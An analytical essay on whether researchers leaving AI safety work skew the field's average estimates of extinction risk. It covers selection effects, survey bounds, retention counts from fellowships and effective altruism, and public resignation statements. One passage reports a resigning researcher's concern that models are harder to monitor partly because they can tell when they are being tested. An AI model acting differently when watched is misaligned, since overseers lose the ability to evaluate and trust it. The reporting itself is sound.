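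Researchers who looked for the same pattern elsewhere mostly failed to find it. Kelly cites a study of a Baha'i group whose failed prediction reduced its size, conviction and enthusiasm. Evaporative cooling alone can't easily explain this, because average conviction should have risen if doubters had left and the others had gone on believing as before. The people who remained must have lost some of their own faith. Among Dutch Jehovah's Witnesses, the failed prediction for 1975 hurt recruitment.

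Melton, in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argued that failed prophecies tend to strengthen religious groups. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, replies that the literature suffers from survivorship bias, because scholars can study a surviving group far more easily than a defunct one. Even among the published cases, he finds that the most common outcome is the end of the group. Kelly writes that, of the five groups Melton counted as survivors, two fell apart immediately and another lost many of its members.

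This removes much of Yudkowsky's reason for thinking that groups commonly become more extreme after a shock. It also provides little evidence about a research community that loses a few doubters each year and has no fixed date on which its prediction fails. The arithmetic is unaffected, because it would hold for any group.

### Why a bigger survey of stayers doesn't help

Suppose the invented community's organisers want to know what the original 100 members thought but can reach only the 80 who stayed. They face non-random missingness, which means that the chance of an answer being missing depends on what the answer would have been. Sixty per cent of the doubters, who would have answered "2 per cent", are missing, compared with 10 per cent of the other members. If 20 members had left regardless of their views, the organisers would have lost about four doubters, 12 middling members and four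 alarmed ones, and the stayers' mean would still have been about 21.4 per cent.

Surveying more stayers gives a more precise estimate of their mean, but it doesn't correct for the doubters who left. If the organisers survey 20 stayers at random, the result will typically miss the stayers' true mean by about 4 points. With 60 stayers the typical miss falls to 1.3 points, and with all 80 it disappears. The organisers then know that the stayers' mean is 23.8 per cent, which is still 2.4 points above the original community's mean.

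The organisers could correct the estimate by weighting the remaining members' answers if they knew what share of each group had stayed. Forty per cent of the doubters and ninety per cent of the others stayed, so each remaining doubter should count as 2.5 people and each of the others as 1.11. That restores the original 20, 60 and 20, and a mean of 21.4. But the organisers can't calculate those rates without knowing how many of the leavers were doubters, which is what they were trying to find out. They could weight by something they know, such as seniority, but that corrects the error only if doubters and other members of equal seniority are equally likely to leave.

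The economist Charles Manski developed a more cautious approach, which starts with what the available answers establish when the missing ones could be anything. Let m be the share of members who left, S the stayers' mean and L the leavers' mean. The original mean is then

(1 − m) × S + m × L

The organisers know that m is 0.2 and S is 23.8 per cent, so the stayers contribute 0.8 × 23.8, or 19.1 points. The organisers don't know L, but it must be between 0 and 100 per cent because it is an average of probabilities.

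- If every leaver's estimate was 0 per cent, the original mean was 19.1 per cent.
- If every leaver's estimate was 100 per cent, it was 19.1 + 20, or 39.1 per cent.

These are the worst-case bounds, the lowest and highest averages possible when the missing answers can take any value. The distance between them is always m × 100 points, so it depends on how many people are missing. The true figure of 21.4 and the stayers' 23.8 both lie between the bounds, so the organisers can't rule out that the leavers thought much the same as everyone else.

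Bounds 20 points apart may seem useless, and the true figure could reach the upper one only if 20 people quit while certain of extinction. The organisers could narrow the range to 19.1 to 23.8 by assuming that the leavers were on average no more worried than the stayers, but this would only persuade people who accept the assumption. The organisers would do better to trace some of the leavers and ask for their estimates.

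The median is more useful here. It is 15 per cent for the original 100 members whether all 20 missing estimates are 0 or all are 100, because 54 stayers gave that answer. The organisers can therefore report it without hearing from any leavers. If the estimates were more spread out, the missing ones would affect the median too, and the organisers could only give a range for it.

### When the most alarmed leave

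Evaporative cooling can also lower the average. If two doubters, six middling members and 12 highly alarmed members leave instead, perhaps to campaign rather than do research, the mean estimate falls from 21.4 per cent to 16.6 per cent among the 80 who remain. This 4.8-point fall is twice as large as the earlier rise. The original mean is much further from 60 per cent than from 2 per cent, so a few departures among the most alarmed can outweigh a larger number among the doubters.

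Departures from both ends can leave the average almost unchanged. If 12 doubters, two middling members and six alarmed members leave, the mean of those who remain is 21.6 per cent, almost exactly what it was, even though the community has lost more than half its doubters. So the fact that people leave AI safety doesn't show that the field's average is too high. The direction of any error depends on who leaves, and the numbers used for that so far are invented.

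### Does departure filter out error?

The argument so far gives a leaver's estimate the same weight as anyone else's, and perhaps it shouldn't. Someone who gives up after six months may have read and understood little. If the people who leave are mostly those who know least, their departure makes the community's estimate more accurate, and 23.8 per cent is a better estimate of the risk than 21.4.

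Yudkowsky has some sympathy with this. He urges groups to tolerate dissenters for longer than seems justified, but he would keep kind, technically uninformed people off a technical mailing list. He cites the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who thought a science makes real progress only once its practitioners stop trying to be understood by outsiders. Sunstein also accepts that a group's more extreme view may be the better one. He thinks polarisation probably fuelled the antislavery movement, and that people with an unpopular idea sometimes need to develop it among themselves before others will listen.

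The objection is irrelevant when the average is meant to describe opinion. If a journalist asks what people who have worked in the field believe, an average of only the stayers omits a fifth of those people, however little they knew. The objection is relevant when the average is meant to estimate the danger itself. Suppose a perfectly informed person would put the chance of extinction at T per cent. Dropping the leavers raises the community's mean from 21.4 to 23.8, which brings it closer to T only if T is above the midpoint, 22.6. Nobody knows T, so a colleague who says the leavers must have been ignorant because their estimates were so low is assuming that T is high.

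To avoid circular reasoning, the colleague would need separate evidence of who knows more, such as a record of past forecasts or a test of technical knowledge. Such a test might not remove many more doubters than believers. If a quarter of each group in the example failed it, the 75 who passed would still average 21.4 per cent. Leaving is a much cruder test of knowledge, because it also depends on pay, grants and how much disagreement a person can stand. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly argued that excluding dissenters helps a group progress faster, but towards the wrong things if it is the wrong group.

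People who know less can also improve an average, as long as their mistakes differ from everyone else's. Suppose the stayers' mean and the leavers' mean each miss T by some amount, that neither group tends to miss in a particular direction, and that their errors are unrelated. Let r be the size of the leavers' typical error divided by the stayers'. Including the leavers, with a fifth of the weight, then gives a smaller typical error than leaving them out whenever

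0.8² + 0.2² × r² < 1

This holds when r is below 3. The leavers could be more than twice as inaccurate as the stayers and including them would still improve the average, because some of the errors cancel. If the two groups' errors have a correlation of 0.5, as they might among people who have read the same essays, the limit drops to about 1.6. If the leavers consistently underestimate the danger because they never understood the arguments, the calculation no longer applies and the objection may well be right.

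A poorly informed member may also hold a fact that nobody else has. Sunstein describes an experiment in which groups of three chose a marketing manager from three candidates. The experimenters made one candidate clearly the best but gave each member only part of the information in the résumés, so members could identify that candidate only by pooling what they knew. Almost no group chose the right person, because members tended to mention what favoured the leading candidate and keep quiet about the rest.

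For the loss of doubters to matter, then, several things would have to be true at once:

- The leavers' estimates differ on average from the stayers'. If they don't, the mean stays where it was however many people go.
- Enough people leave. With the gap of 12 points in the example, losing 2 per cent of members moves the mean by only about 0.2 points, though small losses can add up over a decade.
- Somebody relies on the average. A funder who reads the arguments and ignores the survey will be less affected by who answered it.
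- The leavers knew something that the stayers don't, or made different mistakes, and they took it with them. If a doubter had already given her reasons, her colleagues still have them after she goes, and the average has lost one number.

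## What is known about who leaves AI safety work, and why?

How much departures distort the AI safety field's average risk estimate depends on how many people leave and what they believed when they left. Several training programmes have rough counts of how many former students still work in the field. Older counts exist for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and that led many people to AI safety. But no published study appears to have asked people who left AI safety work for their risk estimates.

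### Changing jobs and leaving the field

People use "leaving AI safety" to describe at least three moves. A researcher may leave the field altogether, for instance to teach mathematics. She may move from one AI safety employer to another. Or she may switch to other AI work, such as making a company's models better at writing code.

Suppose a researcher on an AI company's safety team puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent, while most of her colleagues say 15. If she moves to a research charity, the average estimate on her old team rises and the charity's probably falls, but the field's average does not change. If she moves to the company's coding team, a survey of safety researchers will no longer include her, though a survey of AI researchers in general may. If she becomes a teacher, neither survey will include her.

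Most departures that make the news are changes of employer. When Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported his warning that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic and stayed, then said publicly that he thought the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade was above 10 per cent. So the resignation made an estimate of extinction risk more visible rather than removing one.

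A count of people who have left an organisation will therefore overstate how many estimates the field has lost. A count of people who no longer do safety work will include both people who left AI and people who moved to other work in AI.

### What training programmes know about their alumni

MATS, one of the field's main training programmes, pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for about twelve weeks. According to its call for applications for summer 2026, it has had 446 fellows, and about 80 per cent of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. That would leave around 90 people who don't.

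In the third quarter of 2025, MATS also surveyed its alumni about their jobs, publications and funding, and 123 answered. MATS gives no response rate, but if it invited most of the 446, a little over a quarter replied. It describes the sample as opt-in and heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, as one would expect, since alumni who have left the field have little reason to respond. The results also need care because the breakdown by cohort shows between 83 and 100 per cent of respondents working at an AI safety organisation, while the written summary puts the share at 50 to 80 per cent or more.

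Such a survey can settle little, as the worst-case bounds from the previous section show. Suppose a quarter of alumni replied and 80 per cent of those, or 20 per cent of all alumni, still worked in AI safety. The other three-quarters could all have left or all have stayed, so the true share could be anywhere from 20 to 95 per cent.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay used LinkedIn profiles, so he did not need people to reply. He reviewed 647 profiles of people who had taken part in MATS or one of eight other fellowships, and found that around 80 per cent were working in AI safety. He calls the figure "directional", and he produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, without a formal definition of AI safety work. The profiles include people still on a fellowship, but exclude anyone who left the field and either deleted the fellowship from their profile or never listed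 it.

In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that 4.5 per cent of alumni, or about 30 people, worked for the companies building the most advanced AI, not counting those on explicit safety teams. This is the only figure here for moves from safety training into other AI work. If he didn't count those 30 as working in AI safety, about 15 per cent of the alumni had gone somewhere else entirely or had never found a job in the field.

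The 80 per cent is also hard to turn into an annual leaving rate, because Clay lists retention after one, two and three years among his unanswered questions. The rate would be 20 per cent if everyone had finished one year earlier, but only about 7 per cent if everyone had finished three years earlier.

An older study, *2022 AI alignment course impact*, has a clearer starting group. It follows all 342 people who were offered a place on a 2022 course run by BlueDot Impact, the training organisation that published the study. BlueDot searched for each person's LinkedIn profile, website and blog posts, and sent out an alumni survey in January 2024. It found 123 people (36 per cent) working roughly full-time on AI safety, compared with 18 when the course began.

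Most of the other 219 had never worked in the field, so they shouldn't be counted as having left it. Some may have wanted to work in it but found no job. BlueDot doesn't explain what became of the 219. It describes the 105 extra people as newcomers, which taken literally means that all 18 who already worked in AI safety in 2022 were still there two years later. Those 18 are the people in the study who could have left, but they are far too few to support a retention rate.

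Other programmes have mostly asked people while they were still enthusiastic. ARENA runs a course of about five weeks in London that teaches machine-learning skills for safety research. It surveyed participants in its fourth course on the first and last days, when hardly anyone would have had time to leave the field. The 27 people who attended in September 2025 rated their enjoyment 8.9 out of 10 on average, ARENA reports. AI Safety Camp is another training programme. The discussion under *Funding case AI Safety Camp* includes a testimonial from an alumnus at the safety organisation Apollo Research, who counted five other alumni among his colleagues. Alumni who had left for other careers would have had little reason to join a discussion about whether donors should fund the camp.

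### Older counts from effective altruism

Effective altruists began tracking their members earlier, and some of their counts cover everyone on a list. But their data is less relevant to departures from AI safety, because AI is only one of the movement's causes. Someone can stop calling herself an effective altruist and keep working in AI safety.

*More empirical data on value drift* (Todd, 2020) collected estimates of how many committed members had dropped out, meaning they had stopped both engaging with the community and doing work it considered high-impact. Joey Savoie provided data on two groups of people he knew, sorted by how much they gave. Other data came from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and supports local groups, and from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity.

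| Group | People | Period | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoie's contacts who gave about half their income, or the equivalent | 16 | 5 years | About 2, and about 5 more gave less |
| Savoie's contacts who gave about a tenth | 22 | 5 years | 14 |
| CEA's staff and volunteers in 2011 | 17 | 9 years | 3 |
| Speakers at a 2014 CEA retreat | 24 | 6 years | 1 |
| Others at the same retreat | 45 | 6 years | About 9 |
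| People who had made large career changes after advice from 80,000 Hours | About 27 | About 2 years | 0 |

For the retreat, Todd and his colleagues went through the list of names from what they knew of each person, then checked doubtful cases against records of participation in the movement. They didn't need anyone to reply, so non-response couldn't distort the count. But the people judging who had stayed had stayed themselves, and they didn't record what anyone believed. Todd deliberately avoided asking whether people had dropped out for good or bad reasons.

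More involved people left less often. Todd thought that having friends and colleagues in the movement mattered most, and he guessed that about 10 per cent of the most engaged and socially connected members would become less involved over five years. This fits the assumption behind evaporative cooling that the least committed leave first. But being committed is different from thinking the risk is high. A doubter may stay for close friends in the field, while a very alarmed newcomer who knows nobody may drift away.

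The method of counting can change the answer enormously. Wildeford, in *EA Survey 2018*, compared three ways of estimating how many effective altruists remained after four or five years:

- Matching e-mail addresses between surveys gave about 16 per cent, partly because people change addresses or leave the box blank.
- Comparing the number of people who took an early survey with the number in 2018 who said they had joined by then gave about 60 per cent. Members who joined early but first took the survey later could push this figure up.
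- Extrapolating from one year of records at Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity, gave about 74 per cent.

CEA (2021) found a similar gap. Simple matching, mostly by e-mail address, suggested that 50 to 70 per cent of the people who took part in its projects in 2020 did so again in 2021. When CEA searched by hand for conference attendees who worked at effective altruist organisations, it found signs that 95.3 per cent were still involved. Those employees were surely more committed than the average participant, but some of the people the matching missed were probably still involved too.

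The Giving What We Can records also show how common silent exit can be. Each year 1.7 per cent of members left and another 4.7 per cent "went silent", meaning the organisation had heard nothing from them for two years. So for every member known to have left, nearly three stopped answering. This happened even though the organisation contacted its members roughly once a year and had asked each of them to make a public promise, neither of which an online forum does.

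Later surveys of the movement also tend to miss people who have left. *Updates on community health survey results* covers answers from December 2023 and January 2024, a little over a year after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors. Of those who answered, 5.5 per cent had stopped attending events and 4.3 per cent had stopped working on any of the movement's projects. All of them were still close enough to the community to fill in its survey, so the share of all members who had withdrawn was probably higher.

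### Reasons from people who stayed

Studies of why people leave have mostly asked people other than those who left. For *Retention in EA*, written at CEA in early 2021, West asked about 20 people, mostly organisers of local groups, whom colleagues had recommended for their knowledge of the subject. Eleven said that people leave because they can't find a way to contribute. Nine mentioned poor cultural fit, personal conflict or disagreement about causes, seven mentioned a big life event such as moving or having a child, and five mentioned burnout or mental health.

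A reader asked West to split up the category that nine people had mentioned. Five of the 20 had named cultural fit, four had named personal conflict, and only one had named disagreement about causes. That disagreement may not have been about AI, since effective altruists also argue about animals, global poverty and much else.

This is weak evidence that doubt about AI risk seldom drives people away. An organiser would know that a member had moved to Leeds or had a baby, but a member who had slowly stopped believing the arguments might have told nobody. Several of the people West spoke to also said that departures rarely have a single cause, so someone who had doubts and burned out could be counted only under burnout.

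The movement's 2019 survey reached many more people but again collected reasons second-hand, by asking respondents why people they knew had left. 178 respondents answered about someone who had been highly engaged. In a comment on West's article, a member of the survey team said the list of possible answers was not very comprehensive. It left out personal problems and being too busy, which people often mentioned when they could write freely about what kept them from greater involvement.

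Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on the effective altruism movement's surveys, has tried to survey people who disengaged from the movement, or who encountered its ideas and never joined. *Help needed surveying non-EAs* calls the existing information about why people don't engage "both limited and skewed", and asked readers to pass an anonymous questionnaire to such people. Rethink Priorities had money to recruit up to 200 of them, but it doesn't appear to have published the results. Those results could be the best evidence yet on why people leave effective altruism, though people who left after a bitter argument are less likely to have a friend in the movement who will forward the questionnaire.

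Surveys of AI researchers who have never worked on safety can help explain why people don't enter the field, but not why they leave it. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* describes a survey of people in industry and universities about why they didn't work on safety. It also describes Vael Gates's interviews with close to 100 researchers. Only 39 per cent of them had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, so the rest can't have left the subject over a disagreement.

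### Whom the risk surveys reach

The best-known figures on AI risk come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 e-mail addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI research venues. It received 2,052 replies (10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

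Across three wordings of the question, 1,489 respondents gave an average chance of 18.2 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer to the general wording was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023.

Whether this survey would reach someone who had left AI safety depends on what she did next and when. A researcher who left for a bank in 2021 wouldn't have published in 2023, so she wouldn't have been invited. One who published in 2023 and left the following spring would have received an invitation if she still checked the email address on her paper. One who moved from safety to other AI research and kept publishing would be as easy to reach as before, but the survey would count her as an AI researcher like any other. Many people who work on AI policy or write on AI safety forums have never published at these venues,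 so they wouldn't have been invited even while they were in the field.

Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers think it probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the six venues. Many safety researchers work at those companies, so the survey is a poor guide to what AI safety researchers believe, whether or not they have left.

People who ignored the invitation leave a much larger gap in the data than people who had left. If a tenth of those invited replied and their mean estimate was 18.2 per cent, the mean for everyone invited could be anywhere from about 2 to about 92 per cent, though it is unlikely to be near either end. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates in the 2023 round, which is some reassurance. But it couldn't compare the risk estimates of those who replied with those of people who didn't.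 Researchers who were worried may have been keener to reply, or those who found the subject silly may have been.

Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the risk estimates in the December 2024 survey as 1, 10 and 25 per cent, so about a quarter of respondents put the risk at 1 per cent or less. Low estimates are common among AI researchers in general, but most of the people who give them have presumably never worked in AI safety and can't say which of its arguments fail once you know them well.

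The choice of whom to survey can change estimates of AI risk more than a few departures could. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at an event at Harvard University. Before the event, their average estimate of existential risk from AI was 50.5 per cent, and the median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent band. AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 per cent and a median of 5 per cent on a similar question. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably arose because people who were already worried chose to attend.

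The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for specific predictions about AI, then checks their accuracy over time. Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that in late spring 2026 the institute asked these groups how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 per cent of the world's population.

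A panel of this sort could continue to survey people who leave, because its organisers can keep questioning an expert after she changes career. It would miss someone who left before the institute recruited its experts, unless she was among the forecasters or the public. To judge how well the panel handles departures, a reader would need to know how many of the invited experts declined, how many later stopped answering, and what those who stopped had predicted.

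Interviews with AI safety specialists come closest to sampling the community whose average belief is in question. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024 on behalf of FAR AI, a safety research organisation. He asked for their best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning one that would destroy humanity's long-term potential. He chose them partly for their variety of opinion and partly because they were easy to track down, and he warns that all of them were at least somewhat persuaded that AI posed an existential risk. The sample is therefore unlikely to include doubters who had left the field.

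McLean also missed people at the pessimistic end of the field. He approached staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and whose leaders are among the field's most pessimistic, but none was available. Several interviewees criticised the institute, and he had little chance to include its side. Even so, he found more opposition to the field's standard views than he had expected. Some interviewees thought the movement had been too insular, had lacked independent thought or had put people off with weird or extreme views. If it did put people off, surveys of the field presumably miss some of them.

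Palisade Research, a non-profit, recently recorded 22 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had published 12 of them when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* described the series. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and that safety teams are over-represented. The former employees were not hard to find, since several of them still speak publicly about AI risk.

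### Do leavers hold lower estimates?

Nobody knows who leaves AI safety work, or why. The programmes that traced their alumni recorded jobs, the effective altruists recorded involvement, and the surveys that asked for risk estimates mostly reached people who were still working on AI. Answering the question would require a list of people who left and their risk estimates, and no published study seems to have combined the two.

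Leavers plausibly give lower estimates of the chance of catastrophe than stayers, since someone who puts it at 1 per cent has less reason to turn down a better-paid job than someone who puts it at 30 per cent. But the most alarmed may leave too, to campaign or because they find the work frightening and exhausting. Most of the reasons West's contacts gave, such as having a child or failing to find a useful role, could affect doubters and believers alike. If those reasons account for most departures, the leavers' average estimate may be close to the stayers'.

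The counts allow a rough limit on how much departures could have inflated the average risk estimate. Suppose the people still in the field have a mean estimate of 20 per cent, and that a fifth of those who ever worked in it have left, as the fellowship figures might suggest. If every leaver had put the risk at zero, the mean for everyone would be 16 per cent, so the stayers' mean would be 4 points too high. If two-fifths had left, as Wildeford's comparison of surveys implies for effective altruism, it could be up to 8 points too high. Leavers can't all have thought the risk was zero, so the true error is probably much smaller, and the stayers' mean could instead be too low if leavers gave higher estimates on average.

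The people whose departures make the news seem more worried than their colleagues, but they may not be typical of those who leave. Coxon left Anthropic with a warning, and Jeffrey Ladish, another former employee whom Palisade interviewed, left because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Both men kept working on AI safety after changing employers, and both chose to speak publicly. A researcher who decided that the danger was small and took a job at a hospital would have had much less reason to tell a newspaper.

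## Why do some leavers publish their reasons while others say nothing?

A departure statement is a public essay, letter or post in which someone explains why they left. Most leavers don't appear to write one, though it seems the simplest way to tell former colleagues what they couldn't work out from a silent exit. The best-known statements come from people who think AI is very dangerous.

### Who pays and who gains

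A doubter who has just left an AI safety institute might need two weeks to write a careful essay about her reasons, and it might strain some friendships. Suppose this is as bad for her as losing £4,000. The relief of having explained herself would be worth £500 to her. The essay would also help her 400 former colleagues judge the risk, which would be worth £50 to each of them, or £20,000 in total. If everyone's interests count equally, she should write it. But if she values a pound of benefit to others only a tenth as much as a pound of benefit to herself, the essay is worth £2,500 to her, which is less than the £4,000 loss, so she doesn't write it.

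More generally, a leaver will write if

b + aB > c

where c is the cost to her, b is her own benefit, B is the benefit to everyone else, and a is the weight she gives to other people's benefit compared with her own. Every leaver has this problem, since the writer bears nearly all the cost. Alarmed leavers and doubters differ mainly in how large they think B is.

An alarmed leaver might put the chance of human extinction at 20 per cent and think that her warning would remove one ten-millionth of that danger. With 8 billion people alive, she would expect it to save 160 lives. A doubter who put the chance at 0.5 per cent would expect the same warning to save four. But she would instead argue that the field deserves less effort, so the benefit of her essay depends on what people would do instead. If it led a donor to move £100,000 from AI safety to malaria nets, and nets save one life for every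 £4,000, she would save 25 lives.

If the doubter's essay moved £1 million, it would save 250 lives, and she would have the stronger reason to write. Effective altruists take comparisons like this seriously, so a doubter among them may feel a duty to write. But she has to believe that donors will listen, and she has no deadline, whereas an alarmed leaver may think that a warning could help only in the next few years.

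Hirschman noticed a similar difference among people who leave a country. The settlers who went to America had no thought of improving the places they left, and soon they "couldn't care less" about them. He called them immigrants, as opposed to émigrés, who keep fighting the old regime from outside. He classed the settlers' departures as exits from private goods, which stop mattering to people who give them up. But nobody can escape a danger to everyone by resigning. Someone who leaves an AI company believing that its work could kill everyone is still at risk from that work, while someone who leaves safety research believing that the danger is small can forget about the field.

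Hirschman also thought that sacrificing a lot to leave would affect what people said later. Emigrants who have given up friends and a home badly want the move to have been worth it, so they remember the old country as worse than it seemed at the time. He supports this with a joke about two German immigrants in New York rather than with data. If he is right, readers should be careful with accounts from leavers who sacrificed a lot. The sacrifice is good evidence that these leavers believe what they say, but it may also have made their accounts harsher.

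### Warnings from people who left AI companies

Lichtenberg (2026) compared several public departures from AI companies in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. The table adds a later one, described in Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

| Leaver | Own risk estimate | Main reason given | Early response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, May 2023 | 10 to 20% chance of catastrophe | He now expected general AI much sooner, and wanted to speak freely | Wide coverage, little political action |
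| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | None reported | Safety had lost out to "shiny products" | 6.1 million views |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | None reported | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million views in two days |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | None | AI companies were racing towards systems that nobody could control | Over 100 million views within days; senators and British politicians responded |
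| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | None reported | Releases came too fast for anyone to assess the risks properly | OpenAI defended its safeguards |

Two other departures from OpenAI fit the pattern, and neither announcement included a probability. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and chief scientist, resigned in the same month as Leike amid disputes over how much to prioritize safety. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety, announced in January 2025 that he had left and that the pace of AI development terrified him.

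Hinton told readers more about his beliefs than anyone else in the table. He gave a figure and said he had changed his mind about how far away general AI was. Most of the others explained a judgement about their employer. Those explanations are useful to regulators and job applicants, but they don't help anyone work out whether leavers' risk estimates differ from stayers'.

Coxon's case shows how different the two questions can be. He had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is a claim about his colleagues' estimates. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left because models were becoming harder to monitor as they improved, partly since they could tell when someone was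 testing them, and because the pressure to win was growing. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected any company in a race to start cutting corners.

Coxon's colleagues largely agreed with him about the danger. Evan Hubinger, replying to Coxon's posts, publicly put the risk at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Fortune (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also confirmed some of what Coxon had written. A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called the account "broadly accurate". All three had stayed at the company. Someone who knew only the risk estimates of all four would have had little chance of guessing which of them would resign.

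444's *Felmondott az OpenAI egyik biztonsági vezetője* (2026), a Hungarian news report, attributes the estimate of a risk above 10 per cent to Anthropic itself, although Hubinger had given it as his personal view. Readers who rely on news coverage of departures may therefore mistake one stayer's estimate for a company's official position.

Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon reached more people because he had a better argument. More senior people had said much the same before him. In early 2026, opposition to data centres became the majority view in American polls, which meant many more people were ready to hear bad news about AI. Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people repeat it, whether or not it is true. The number of views a statement gets therefore doesn't show how much it should change anyone's estimate. For the same reasons,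 a leaver can't predict how much publishing will harm her.

Coxon lost more than most by leaving. He resigned two months before he would have owned any of his Anthropic shares, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that in November he called the OpenAI stake "blood money" and admitted that he liked money. People on social media ridiculed him, and a few days later he promised its full value to AI safety organisations. By then the media attention had also taken a personal toll. His resignation became one of the most widely read in the industry, but according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he had at first decided to leave without speaking out.

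Robinson hired a public relations firm to prepare for the attention, though he said the decision to speak was his alone. He had led the safety reports for 12 major model releases in three and a half years at OpenAI, and he drew on that experience in *The Atlantic*. He argued that OpenAI releases a system, finds the problems and then strengthens the safeguards, and that this makes occasional failures inevitable, with bigger failures as the models improve. He wanted AI companies to plan as slowly and with as many backups as nuclear power stations do. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to. Because his argument is specific, outsiders can check parts of this disagreement against the company's record, which they couldn't do with a general warning.

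Some departure statements aren't about catastrophic risk. A research scientist who left Google DeepMind in 2026 wrote a long account of trying to stop Google from selling AI to the Pentagon without limits on autonomous weapons. He had emailed three chief executives, gathered about 250 colleagues' signatures and drafted 25 pages of proposed contract terms. He resigned after Google signed anyway. A count of "safety resignations" might include him, but his reasons would be just as strong for someone who thought AI would never threaten humanity's survival.

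Some people who speak publicly about leaving did not choose to leave. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said the three had mishandled sensitive information, while they said they believed they had been punished for advocating safety. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a post Balesni wrote while he still worked there, in which he put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 per cent. Wang had posted that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of the staff at the leading companies. Far more people have therefore warned of the danger while staying in their jobs than when leaving them.

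### Accounts from people who stopped believing

Statements by people who came to think the danger was small are harder to find. A mathematician and computer scientist posted one on the Effective Altruism Forum after deciding against a career in AI safety. The writer had noticed three sources of bias, including language and vanity. The term "self-driving car" suggests something with intentions, while "pre-driven car" suggests a machine following its makers' rules. Vanity came in because someone who already had interesting, well-paid and respected work had only cosmic importance left to wish for, and preventing human extinction offered it.

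The third bias was that people may multiply a gigantic benefit by a probability that is much too large. They write the number of lives the universe could hold as a power of ten, so they are used to enormous figures. But they write probabilities as percentages, and hardly anyone would write a percentage with 30 zeros after the decimal point. The writer did not estimate the danger itself, but thought there was a good case that AI safety work had less than a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of being effective. Only a rough draft supported that figure, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could justify so much confidence.

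The biases explain why someone might believe in AI risk without good reason, but they don't show that the belief is false, since a vain person can be right. The writer, a doubter, offered to post arguments about AI itself if readers wanted them, and several said they did.

Another former believer posted a more direct criticism on the same forum. After about ten years of treating AI as humanity's greatest threat, the writer had changed sides because of the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that people create explanations that weren't already contained in any data. The writer concluded that language models, which recombine what people have already written, won't turn into minds just because companies make them larger. The writer gave no risk estimate, and couldn't consistently have given one while also arguing that nobody can forecast the growth of knowledge. Colleagues could at least dispute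 this reasoning, but a long exchange in the comments was about the writing. A reader had noticed that an AI system helped write the post, and several replies discussed whether that had made the prose worse.

Both writers had held the beliefs of AI safety, and one had considered working in the field, but neither describes leaving a job in it, so they are only loosely comparable to Robinson, who could describe his work from the inside.

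In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere quotes a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on clear thinking. The co-founder, who had since left, claimed that the workshops had partly served to frighten people about AI and recruit them, and that the people running them had usually hidden this knowingly. The claim concerns how people came to believe in the risk, and the co-founder didn't say how large the risk was. The co-founder made it in a Facebook thread, in answer to a bystander's question, and perhaps nobody outside would have heard it otherwise.

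### Do arguments for high risk pile up?

Sempere thinks the silence of unconvinced people distorts the debate. He put the chance of doom from AI at around 10 per cent, but he distrusted estimates of 80 per cent by 2070. A small, clever community had spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community had spent comparable effort looking for arguments that it isn't.

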